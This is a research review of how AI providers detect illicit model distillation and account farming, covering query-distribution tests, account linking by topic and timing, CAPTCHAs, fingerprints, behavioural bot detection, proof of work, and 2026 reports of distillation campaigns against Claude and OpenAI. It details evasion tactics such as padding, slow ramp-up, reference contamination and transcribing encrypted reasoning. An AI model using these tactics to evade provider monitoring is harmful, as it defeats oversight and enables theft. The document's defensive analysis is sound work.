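A distiller's questions need not add up to anything harmful, so a list of dangerous components does not help. The provider can instead check whether a batch of prompts as a whole differs from normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They converted the prompts into embeddings and compared a window of incoming prompts with a reference batch of innocent ones:

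MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing innocent batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack prompts and innocent prompts. With windows of 1,500 prompts, the detector had a false-positive rate of 0.3%. It caught every window in which at least a quarter of the prompts came from the attacker, 93.7% of those in which a tenth did, and 59.0% of those in which a twentieth did. Larger windows made detection much more reliable, as the theory of accumulating evidence predicts. On five of the pairings, when a twentieth of the prompts came from the attacker, the detector caught 74.4%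 of windows of 1,500 prompts but 1.2% of windows of 100. PRADA in its original form was useless on text, raising alarms on 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of attackers.

In another test, the attacker chose prompts that looked more like innocent ones. When attack prompts made up 5% of a window, this mimicry reduced detection from 84% to between 70% and 78%. The accuracy of the copied model, which judged whether film reviews were positive, also fell, from 76% to 67%. Once attack prompts made up 10% of the window, the mimicry did not help.

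Contaminating the reference batch did more damage. When 1% of the supposedly innocent reference prompts came from the attacker, detection at a twentieth roughly halved, to 31%. With 5% contamination, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of clean windows, because clean traffic no longer matched the reference.

The experiment's design probably contributed to the low false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues split each set of innocent prompts at random into reference and test data, so the two did not differ in date or source. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on successive weeks of real chat traffic and got a false-alarm rate of 11.6% with a threshold meant to give 1%.

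### Linking accounts by what they ask

After finding an unusual window, the provider still does not know which accounts to investigate. Khilar assumes that payments and network addresses have failed to link the accounts, and tests whether their prompts can. The study uses WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treats each disguised network address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on 56 weeks of traffic, fixed every setting, and then tested them once on 17 later weeks. In each test, 50 accounts from a simulated campaign replaced 50 ordinary ones. The campaign accounts together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, roughly 33 each, so none stood out by volume.

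The most robust detector works as follows:

1. It summarises the topics of each account's prompts for the week.
2. It removes what was normal over the previous four weeks, leaving each account's deviation from ordinary traffic.
3. It compares accounts in pairs, looking only at whether their deviations point in the same direction.
4. It picks out the group that agrees most and scores how concentrated its topics are. If the score is higher than nearly all those from past weeks, it raises an alarm.

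Comparing the directions in which accounts deviate from expected use helps detect misuse padded with ordinary questions. Suppose two accounts normally send 60 and 40 more maths questions than expected. Padding might reduce these figures to 30 and 20, but both accounts would still send more maths questions than expected. An earlier version of the detector also took the size of each deviation into account, which made padded accounts easy to miss.

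To find out how much stealth reduced the data's usefulness for distillation, Khilar also trained a small model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each type of campaign and measured its improvement on a set of school maths problems.

| Traffic from the test accounts | Weeks caught, size and direction | Weeks caught, direction only | Points gained by the small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
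| Maths questions from a public dataset | 86% | 100% | 10.4 |
| The same, half padded with real users' prompts | 0% | 57% | 7.6 |
| Real users' prompts, selected to favour maths | 0% | 4% | 2.2 |
| An innocent team running a maths test from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | not applicable |

False alarms occurred in just under 2% of weeks, about twice the intended rate. Detectors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing in the development weeks, so linking accounts was essential here.

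The detector finds groups of accounts whose topics have shifted together, but it cannot distinguish groups that are distilling a model from groups that are evaluating one before buying it. Khilar concludes that the provider can detect a campaign only when its accounts stand out more than those of every innocent group active in the same week.

How much evading detection reduces the gain from copying is less certain. The best undetected campaign used prompts that another model had rewritten to sound like those of real users. It improved the student model by 4.4 points, 42% of the gain from the easily detected campaign, but this result comes from one very small student model, two runs and one kind of maths. Student models that already had the skill mostly needed to learn the answer format, and padded or natural-looking prompts taught them that just as well. A laboratory whose own model is nearly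 as good as the one it is copying might therefore lose little by evading detection.

Starting slowly weakened detection more than padding did. When the campaign grew gradually over the weeks from which the detector learned its thresholds, the direction-only method's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the rates of two other detectors fell to 2% or less. The main drawback for the adversary is that the campaign takes longer. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old thresholds so that staff can notice when the current ones have drifted.

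Prompt content was most useful when combined with other evidence. In the development weeks, the group flagged by an alarm from the size-and-direction version was almost entirely colluding accounts, but it contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign. If the provider already knew 30% of the campaign's accounts, comparing directions recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. However, that test used the campaign's true size and thresholds set with knowledge of the answers, so a provider should expect to do worse.

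Writing style seems to link prompts to users less reliably than topic does. In *PromptPrint* (2026), a method based on surface style could distinguish users on average but identified a prompt's writer only 24.9% of the time, because people write differently when asking for code than when asking for facts. A provider looking for a banned customer has an even harder problem, because a prompt may come from someone the provider has never seen before. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) calls this open-set attribution.

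### Linking accounts by when they ask

Accounts that ask about different things may still run on the same system. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, linked such accounts using only when requests arrived and answers finished.

Suppose that a campaign has 40 keys and eight copies of a script, called workers. Each worker waits for an answer and then sends its next request on a randomly chosen key. At most eight requests are ever in progress, and the number stays fairly steady, because a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another. If 40 unrelated customers held the keys, the number would rise and fall much more. Khilar expresses the difference as a ratio:

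*R* = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each key

Unrelated keys give an *R* of about 1. Eight workers that are each busy 80% of the time give about 0.2.

Timing worked best for extending a list of suspects. Khilar gave the method a fifth of a campaign's keys and had it rank all the other keys. After 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a key from the campaign above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for several common ways of sharing keys. The tests included campaigns planted among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in a production log from Chutes, a service that runs AI models. Khilar also found two apparent relays in that log, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had made almost identical numbers of requests.

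Such rankings can still put innocent accounts near the top. In one live test with 703 keys, a campaign's keys outranked unrelated ones 94% of the time, but when the shortlist had as many keys as the campaign, only 72% of those listed belonged to it. For AI agents that kept one key for each task and paused to use other tools, the ranking was no better than chance. A search of the Chutes log that started without any suspects failed to find the planted rotating pools.

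Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a campaign that rotated through its keys. Campaigns in which each worker kept to one key escaped detection because their records look the same as those of honest customers who each run one batch job. Using one key per worker did not reduce throughput when rate limits were loose, but it cut throughput to 55–61% of normal when limits were tight and workers scarce.

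A provider can also interfere with the traffic and observe the effect. In Khilar's experiments, the server decided at random, with equal odds, whether to delay the end of each answer by 150 milliseconds. If requests on another key then tended to start later after delayed answers than after undelayed ones, the same worker was probably using both keys. An adversary cannot contaminate this test in advance, because the provider generates the random choices itself. However, random pauses of up to two seconds in the client hid the effect in a 36-minute trial.

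Khilar's study of prompts simulates a blunter version, in which the provider slows a suspected group at random times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. This method caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. Timing, like content, can't distinguish a campaign from a company that spreads one queue of work over ten of its own keys.

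### How laboratory traffic differs from a provider's

In the tests on WildChat, the colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in a window, whereas fifty colluders among 100,000 customers would make up 0.05%. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught the campaigns while keeping false alarms under control. The detectors could still have recognised the colluding group if it had been pointed out, but they could not find it among so many others.

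The ordinary users differ too. WildChat contains people chatting, whereas many API customers send templates and run automated evaluations, which may make them look more coordinated. Even within WildChat, Khilar's measure of how far innocent accounts move together rose from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later ones, where 1 means they do so only by chance. A provider would have to measure its own traffic before trusting any published threshold.

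None of these experiments simulated a proxy reseller that mixes distillation with the requests of real customers. When Khilar's simulated distillers hid, they did badly because they ran out of prompts that were both useful and natural, but customers keep sending a reseller new ones. Resellers may still be detectable because they combine several people's conversations in one account, but nobody has tested this in a controlled study.

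Laboratory researchers also know which accounts are guilty, which providers usually do not. No public dataset of real, labelled misuse exists, so Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated the logs of an invented provider. Lee trained a detector on the labels that a safety team would plausibly have, which arrive late and contain mistakes. On a combined measure of precision and true-positive rate, the detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the safety team's labels. The size of this gap depends on Lee's guesses about the team's errors, such as the assumption that it would only ever identify 10% of distillation sessions, typically after 90 days. But a provider that had only its own suspension records to check against could easily mistake a good detector for a bad one.

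## Experiments on client-side checks, and comparisons with server records

Researchers who test client-side checks can usually avoid the labelling problem that limits studies of provider logs. They can build a website, invite people and send bots to it, and record which visits came from which. However, almost all of these experiments test whether a check can tell that a visitor is a machine. Visitors to a model API are nearly always machines, so the results do not transfer directly.

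### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photographs of a certain object. The server checks the answer, so a bot cannot pass merely by reporting success, and a person or program has to solve the puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most common kind, often requires only a click on a box while it analyses the visitor's behaviour, and sometimes adds a picture puzzle.

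In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds that popular websites use. They compared the results with those of the best automated attacks in earlier research.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: time | People: accuracy | Bots: time | Bots: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
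| reCAPTCHA, click only | 3–5 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest, sliding puzzle | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

The bots appear to beat people at every type of puzzle. The comparison is rough, but none of the puzzles gives people a clear advantage. The figures for bots come from separate papers, not from a test on the same puzzles, and some of the figures for people are probably too low. For distorted text, "accuracy" means how often people who saw the same image gave the same answer, and ignoring capital letters raises the average from 65% to 85%. The 71–85% for the click-only test matches the share of participants to whom Google showed no pictures, so it may not measure mistakes.

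General-purpose AI models were at first worse at CAPTCHAs than programs written for the job, but later results suggest that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. On *Open CaptchaWorld*, a benchmark of 225 puzzles of 20 modern types, people solved 93.3% and the best AI agent solved 40.0%. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reached 46.8% on the same benchmark by adding software that leads a model through each puzzle in structured steps. *Reasoning Under Vision* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that most commercial models fail unless they reason step by step. According to ZDNet Korea's report on the study, models that answered immediately averaged 15.7%, whereas an agent designed for the task averaged 83.9% on seven types of puzzle.

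A success rate of 40% may also be enough for an adversary, because many sites let visitors try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing within three attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is 78% when *p* is 40% and 94% when it is 60%. *COGNITION* (2025) uses a similar calculation and treats 40% as the level at which a puzzle stops working. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, from the bot-detection vendor Roundtable, measured success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles.

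Some newer designs have done better. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports a large gap between people and agents that ran on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents often looked at the right part of the picture but clicked when they should have dragged. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed, but capable models can still fail. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) describes a transcript in which one of Anthropic's most capable models reconsidered a simple odd-one-out puzzle for so long that the puzzle expired.

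A short program may easily solve a puzzle that a general AI model cannot. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) describes a test of puzzles in which the visitor rotates part of a photograph until it lines up. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven out of ten right. A script that used circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s solved all ten, taking 0.006 seconds each. Tests on AI models therefore cannot show that a CAPTCHA is secure, since an adversary needs only one method that works. Searles and colleagues note that bot operators also often send CAPTCHAs to businesses that pay people to solve them.

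CAPTCHAs also drive away honest users. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started left before the end, even though they would have been paid for finishing. Participants who thought they were testing account creation were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the task was to solve CAPTCHAs. The study doesn't show whether people left because they disliked the puzzles or because they were bored with ten sign-up forms in a row. In a case study closer to ordinary use, which the United Nations University (UNU) cites, one site's sign-up rate rose from 48% to 64% after it replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible checks.

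As the answers have become less informative, designers have paid more attention to how visitors reach them. In one setting of *HLL* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents, an agent must give the right answer and also pass checks on how it interacted with the page.

### Browser fingerprints

A browser fingerprint is a device fingerprint built from what the browser reports, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Detection services compare it with the fingerprints of automation software, so bot operators make their browsers report different values.

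For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought bot traffic from 20 services that advertised it as realistic or undetectable. They gave each service its own unpublished web address on a test site and recorded only visits to those addresses, so they knew that every visitor was a bot and which service had sent it. The site received 507,080 requests over three months in 2023, and two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, classified each one.

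DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) Their makers had advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. BotD caught almost all requests from one service and none from three others, and several services that evaded one detector well did badly against the other. Requests with a particular value for a single attribute almost always passed BotD.

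The bots had changed their fingerprints but had not kept the details consistent. Visitors that claimed to be iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones have only 12. One service sold traffic from Europe, and 99.83% of its requests had European network addresses, but only 56% of the browsers reported a matching time zone. Requests with the same cookie, which should have come from one device, reported several types of processor.

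Venugopalan and colleagues turned such contradictions into rules and applied them to the requests that the detectors had passed.

| Method | Share caught with DataDome | Share caught with BotD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| Plus contradictions within a request | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| Plus contradictions between requests | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| Plus both | 76.88% | 70.86% |

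The rules flagged nearly half of the traffic each detector had missed. They worked almost as well on the one-fifth of requests that the researchers had set aside for testing. But those requests came from the same 20 services, which had not had a chance to react to the rules. A bot that reports consistent false details would pass, though its operator would have to keep dozens of related attributes in agreement.

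On 2,206 requests from students, the rules had a false-positive rate of 3.16%. They also flagged every test request from Tor, a browser that hides its users' location. If 1 request in 100 came from a bot, about four out of five flagged requests would come from people, even if DataDome made no mistakes. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. This lets most of the people through but, given the results above, may also let through many of the bots.

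The time-zone rule combines server-side and client-side data. The server records the network address and the browser reports the time zone. Neither is suspicious by itself, but false data from a client can help the provider when it conflicts with a record that the caller cannot edit.

The network records showed that 82.54% of the bot requests came from networks on public blocklists, and many of these networks belonged to cloud companies. That is a larger share than either commercial detector caught, though the study does not report how many real visitors would be turned away by using such a list. A model provider could not block these networks on its API, because its honest customers run their programs in the same data centres.

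### Web logs and mouse movements tested on the same bots

Researchers have used pointer movements and typing rhythm to detect bots for more than a decade. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), for example, used both to find programs that posted spam on blogs. *Detection of Advanced Web Bots* (Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, 2021) offers the most direct comparison of this evidence with server records, because it tests two detectors on the same visits.

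The server-side detector used web logs, the server's records of the pages and files each visitor requested. It calculated up to 19 features of each visit, such as its length, the share of requests that produced errors and the variation in the time between requests. Four standard classifiers scored the visit, and the detector averaged their scores. The client-side detector used a script in the page to record where the pointer went and when. It turned the path on each page into an image, and a neural network classified the images. If the network classified most of the pages in a visit as a bot's, the detector classified the whole visit as a bot's.

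Iliou and colleagues wrote two kinds of bot that ran in a real browser. The "moderate" bots followed links at random, without pausing, and moved the pointer between them in straight lines. The "advanced" bots tended to stay on one topic, paused longer on longer pages and swept the pointer along lines of text, as some people do when they read. They left out simple scripts, which never move a pointer and are easy to recognise.

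Each kind of bot made 50 visits, and people made another 50. The detectors were trained on 35 visits from each group, so each test used 15 visits by people and 15 by bots.

| Evidence | Moderate bots: accuracy | Advanced bots: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web logs | 90% (27 of 30 visits) | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Mouse movements | 100% (30 of 30) | 93% (28 of 30) |
| Bot if either detector says so | 97% (29 of 30) | 90% (27 of 30) |
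| Average of the two scores | 100% (30 of 30) | 97% (29 of 30) |
| Mouse score if it is clear, otherwise the average | 100% (30 of 30) | 100% (30 of 30) |

The mouse-movement detector did better than the web-log detector against both kinds of bot, but with the advanced bots it classified only two more visits correctly. The web-log detector missed three of the 15 advanced bots and wrongly flagged one person. The mouse detector caught every bot but flagged two of the 15 people, a false-positive rate that would be far too high on a site with few bots. Because the two detectors made different errors, combining their scores worked better than using either one alone. Flagging every visit that either detector flagged added their false alarms together.

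The human visitors in this first test were the researchers. They repeated the test with 28 new volunteers, evaluating the detectors only on people whose visits were not in the training data. The detector based on mouse movements again did better than the one based on web logs. Combining the two was only slightly better than using mouse movements alone. The improvement was statistically significant for a mixture of bots but not for the advanced bots alone. Both detectors did better than in the first test, apparently because the volunteers' behaviour was more varied while the bots still resembled one another. An adversary who made each bot behave differently might remove that advantage.

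Detecting bots from web logs seems to be harder on real sites. An earlier study by Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, *Towards a framework for detecting advanced Web bots* (2019), used the logs of a public web server. The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people and on bots) was more than 95% when the bots made no attempt to hide, but about 55% when they imitated a browser. Guessing would give 50%. The 87% from the laboratory may therefore overstate how well server-side detection works on real sites. The mouse detector's 93% may also be an overstatement, because that detector has had no comparable test on a public site.

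Visitors can also block the script that the mouse detector depends on, but they cannot use a site without leaving entries in its logs. A missing recording is weak evidence of a bot, since people who use a touchscreen or only a keyboard do not move a pointer. Iliou and colleagues did not test bots that replay a real person's recorded movements.

Later research has studied replay and used machine learning to train bots to move and browse more like people. Detectors that do well on ordinary bots generally do much worse against good imitators and need frequent retraining. One proposed defence against replay is to rearrange the page at random, so that a recorded path no longer leads to the right buttons.

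### AI browsing agents

An AI browsing agent is a program that uses a model to operate a web browser for a user. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven of them, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made about 1,000 visits to a test site, where it booked flights, shopped or posted in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could distinguish the students from the agents and identify each agent.

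The study measured the classifier by F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate into a single number of at most 1. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.999 with typing, scrolling and pointer behaviour, and 1.00 with both. The agents were easy to recognise because they did not imitate human pointer movement or typing. Their pointers jumped straight to the click location. Several agents pasted their text or filled in the field directly, and others typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys. People typed more slowly and far less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

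The behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. Adding fingerprints raised it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the experiment probably made fingerprints look more useful than they are. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on a few test machines or on their makers' servers, so people and agents never had the same fingerprint. An agent running in a customer's own browser would presumably have much the same fingerprint as the customer.

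Wang and colleagues also switched on the controls against AI bots in Cloudflare's free service. The controls fully blocked one agent, Manus, but the other six completed the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the service probably recognised Manus by the way it identified itself.

These results come from commercial products that were not designed to evade detection. Someone who wanted to evade it could add curved pointer paths and irregular typing, as Iliou and colleagues' bots did in part. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence about detecting determined adversaries, but they suggest that a site could recognise many ordinary customers' agents today.

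It is less clear what a site should do with that knowledge. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to open an account with a model provider and create an API key. A behavioural check would correctly detect that a machine filled in the form, but if the provider treated this as a sign of account farming, it would turn away a paying customer. Such mistakes would become more common as more people used agents.

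CAPTCHAs are no better at separating these cases. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a system that hands control to the user when the agent encounters a CAPTCHA. The user solves it in 15 to 20 seconds, and the agent then continues. The solved CAPTCHA tells the site that a person was present for those few seconds, which would also be true if an account farmer had paid a stranger to solve it.

Agents could instead identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, an agent's operator signs part of each request with a cryptographic key, so the site can verify whose agent is visiting. This is stronger evidence of identity than a name in a header, which anybody can copy. But at least four of the seven agents did not take part, and operators that want to avoid detection have no reason to. The signature also doesn't show what the user wants. Its main value may be that a site knows which company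 to complain to when an agent misbehaves.

*A Whole New World* (2025) points out that a malicious site can detect an AI agent and show it different pages from the ones people see. An agent that looks like a person is harder to target this way, so some honest users may prefer one. Disguise alone is therefore not good evidence of bad intent.

### Proof of work

In a proof-of-work check, the caller's computer must solve a mathematical puzzle before it gets a response. In the best-known version, HashCash, the server sends a random string, and the client looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with *k* zero bits. A hash function turns any text into an apparently random number of fixed length, so the only practical way to find a suitable ending is trial and error. This takes 2^*k* attempts on average, so 20 zero bits require about a million attempts, and each extra bit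 doubles the work. The server can verify the answer by computing a single hash.

The client cannot fake this result, unlike a browser fingerprint. But the answer proves only that some computer did the work, and honest callers have to do it too. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tried to place most of the burden on adversaries by making the puzzles harder for suspicious accounts. They tested the idea on image classifiers, against attackers who wanted to train a copy. It works as follows:

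1. For each query, the server consults up to 250 models, each trained on part of its data. The more they disagree about the label, the more the answer is likely to reveal.
2. The server adds this amount to the account's running total and compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. The time needed for the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

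The results for a classifier of handwritten digits show how much depends on the attacker's data:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest user | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| Attacker with computer-generated images | 2,000,000 | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 95.2% |
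| Attacker with real images of digits | 8,000 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |

The attacker with unrelated photographs had to wait almost 300 times as long. The attacker with real digits made the best copy and was delayed by only eight seconds, because those queries looked like an honest user's. The client does the work, but the protection depends on the server's ability to tell users apart, so it fails where server-side analytics fails. Illicit distillation with ordinary questions would resemble the last row of the table.

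The experiment measured time, but money may matter more to an organised adversary. The 21,283 seconds are about six hours for one processor. At an illustrative price of 5 cents an hour to rent a processor core, the puzzles would add about 30 cents to the cost of 10,000 answers. The attacker could also avoid most of the delay by solving puzzles on many machines at once.

Account farming is also a problem, because each new account's total starts at zero. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing each puzzle's difficulty on the query alone, so that using extra accounts would not make the puzzles easier, but they leave this for future work. This change would also remove the record of earlier queries that lets the server recognise an unusual account.

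### From websites to model APIs

An API call includes no pointer movements, and the prompt arrives all at once, however long it took to write. Often there is no browser either, so there is no screen size or font list to check. The closest parallel on the web is the sites Help Net Security describes, whose visitors turn off JavaScript. Those sites cannot measure movements or timing on the visitor's machine and can only use a puzzle. A model API could not use even a puzzle, because it would block its customers' own programs.

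The findings about CAPTCHAs, fingerprints and movements do apply to sign-up pages and chat sites, but a sign-up check happens only once per account. If someone spends 20 seconds on a CAPTCHA and the account then makes 10,000 requests before it is banned, the check requires 0.002 seconds of human work per request. Someone using a stolen key doesn't go through sign-up at all.

API server logs contain similar information to website logs about volume, timing and errors. The accuracy figures do not apply to APIs, however, because Iliou and colleagues trained their detectors to separate people from programs. In their comparison, detection based on client-side evidence worked better where people use a mouse. A bare API call provides no such evidence, so only the weaker detector, which uses server logs, could still run.

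Looking for contradictions seems easier to transfer to APIs. An API request that claimed to come from the provider's own coding tool but opened its connection in a way the tool never does would deserve a closer look. This is a conjecture, since Venugopalan and colleagues studied only browsers. A mismatch would show only that the caller had misdescribed its software, which some developers do for harmless reasons.

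Proof of work needs no browser, so an API could use it unchanged. The customers who send the most requests would have to do the most computation, and many of them are honest businesses. They already pay for every token, so a provider that wants to make requests more expensive can raise its prices and earn the extra revenue. The one advantage of proof of work over higher prices is that a thief with a stolen key would have to solve the puzzles, whereas the victim pays the token fees.

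## Provider and government reports of detected campaigns

In 2026, AI companies and the US government published accounts of real misuse campaigns, most of them about illicit distillation. The operators had resources that no simulated adversary had, including thousands of accounts at a time and real customers whose requests they could forward. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The providers and agencies name the companies they hold responsible, but outsiders can check few of these allegations.

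### Campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its response) made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's campaign made up only about 1% of the total, but Anthropic gave the most detail about how its accounts were connected. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if one system were spreading work among them. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic attributed it by matching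 metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It attributed MiniMax's campaign through metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

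*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. In its September report, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows the model being trained how to reach an answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used this reasoning to train several versions of its Qwen models.

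Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using certain coding tools and sent their requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

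The laboratory studies of query records did not simulate this kind of relay, in which real customers write the prompts. Some of DeepSeek's customers used Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program, so some of the relayed requests began in a genuine client. A client-side check that looked only for signs of that program could have let those requests through, depending on what DeepSeek changed before forwarding them.

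Two smaller campaigns reused existing text. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, sent Claude's captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days of June and says Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude, using more than 1,500 accounts for over 400,000 requests in 20 days. Most of this traffic started just as a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending. Anthropic suspects the company offered the trial to collect material.

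The totals count exchanges that Anthropic observed, and not all of them became training data. Some of Moonshot's traffic may have only served its customers. The increase since February is hard to interpret. Anthropic saw about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign it disclosed earlier. This could reflect more distillation, better detection or the inclusion of requests relayed for customers.

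Some distillation creates no suspicious traffic. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's use of Claude. Those people were using Claude for their own needs, so Anthropic could not have known from their requests that somebody would later sell the transcripts. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases from SenseTime's own requests, because the company used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

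### The July campaign against OpenAI, and Google's case

OpenAI described a campaign against its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026). The operators wanted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI leaves out of the visible answer. Tom's Hardware explains in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the customer's software receives this reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with later requests, so OpenAI does not have to store it. In one method, the operators left the encryption intact, moved the encrypted text into a different conversation and asked a model there to transcribe it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek did much the same with Claude.

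The activity began on 1 July at a low volume. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. It then describes a cluster of more than 15,000 users with related prompts, which OpenAI had fully disrupted by 28 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) says the number of suspicious users climbed to 15,000, but the Tribune's wording suggests that investigators followed the prompts to accounts that were already there. If so, the first count had found only about a quarter of the cluster.

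OpenAI ended the operation within four days of the spike, but by then the operators had been active for more than three weeks. This fits Khilar's finding that slow-starting campaigns are harder to detect, though one case is weak evidence. It is also unclear how much the operators gained. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say which models the operators had targeted.

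Independent researchers, as well as distillers, sent such requests. The researchers tested related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, the same week the campaign began, and reported them to the companies. A detector that matched only the pattern could have flagged the researchers too.

Google's published case is much smaller. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported early in 2026 that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent Claude that many requests in about 50 minutes. Google may have noticed the campaign early, faced less distillation, or seen only part of what there was.

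### Signals that providers disclosed

The providers name most of the signals that helped them detect campaigns but rarely explain how much each contributed. The table lists these signals and the known ways operators weaken them.

| Signal | How it appeared | How operators weakened it | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared payment methods | Anthropic found them among DeepSeek's accounts | Alibaba's first pool of accounts paid with virtual cards | Server-side |
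| Synchronised timing | The same DeepSeek accounts sent requests at coordinated times | None reported | Server-side |
| Repeated prompt structure | Related prompts led OpenAI to a cluster of 15,000 users | One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique | Server-side |
| Request metadata | Anthropic matched it to staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot | Some third-party services hide it automatically, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI | Recorded on the server, but callers supply some of it |
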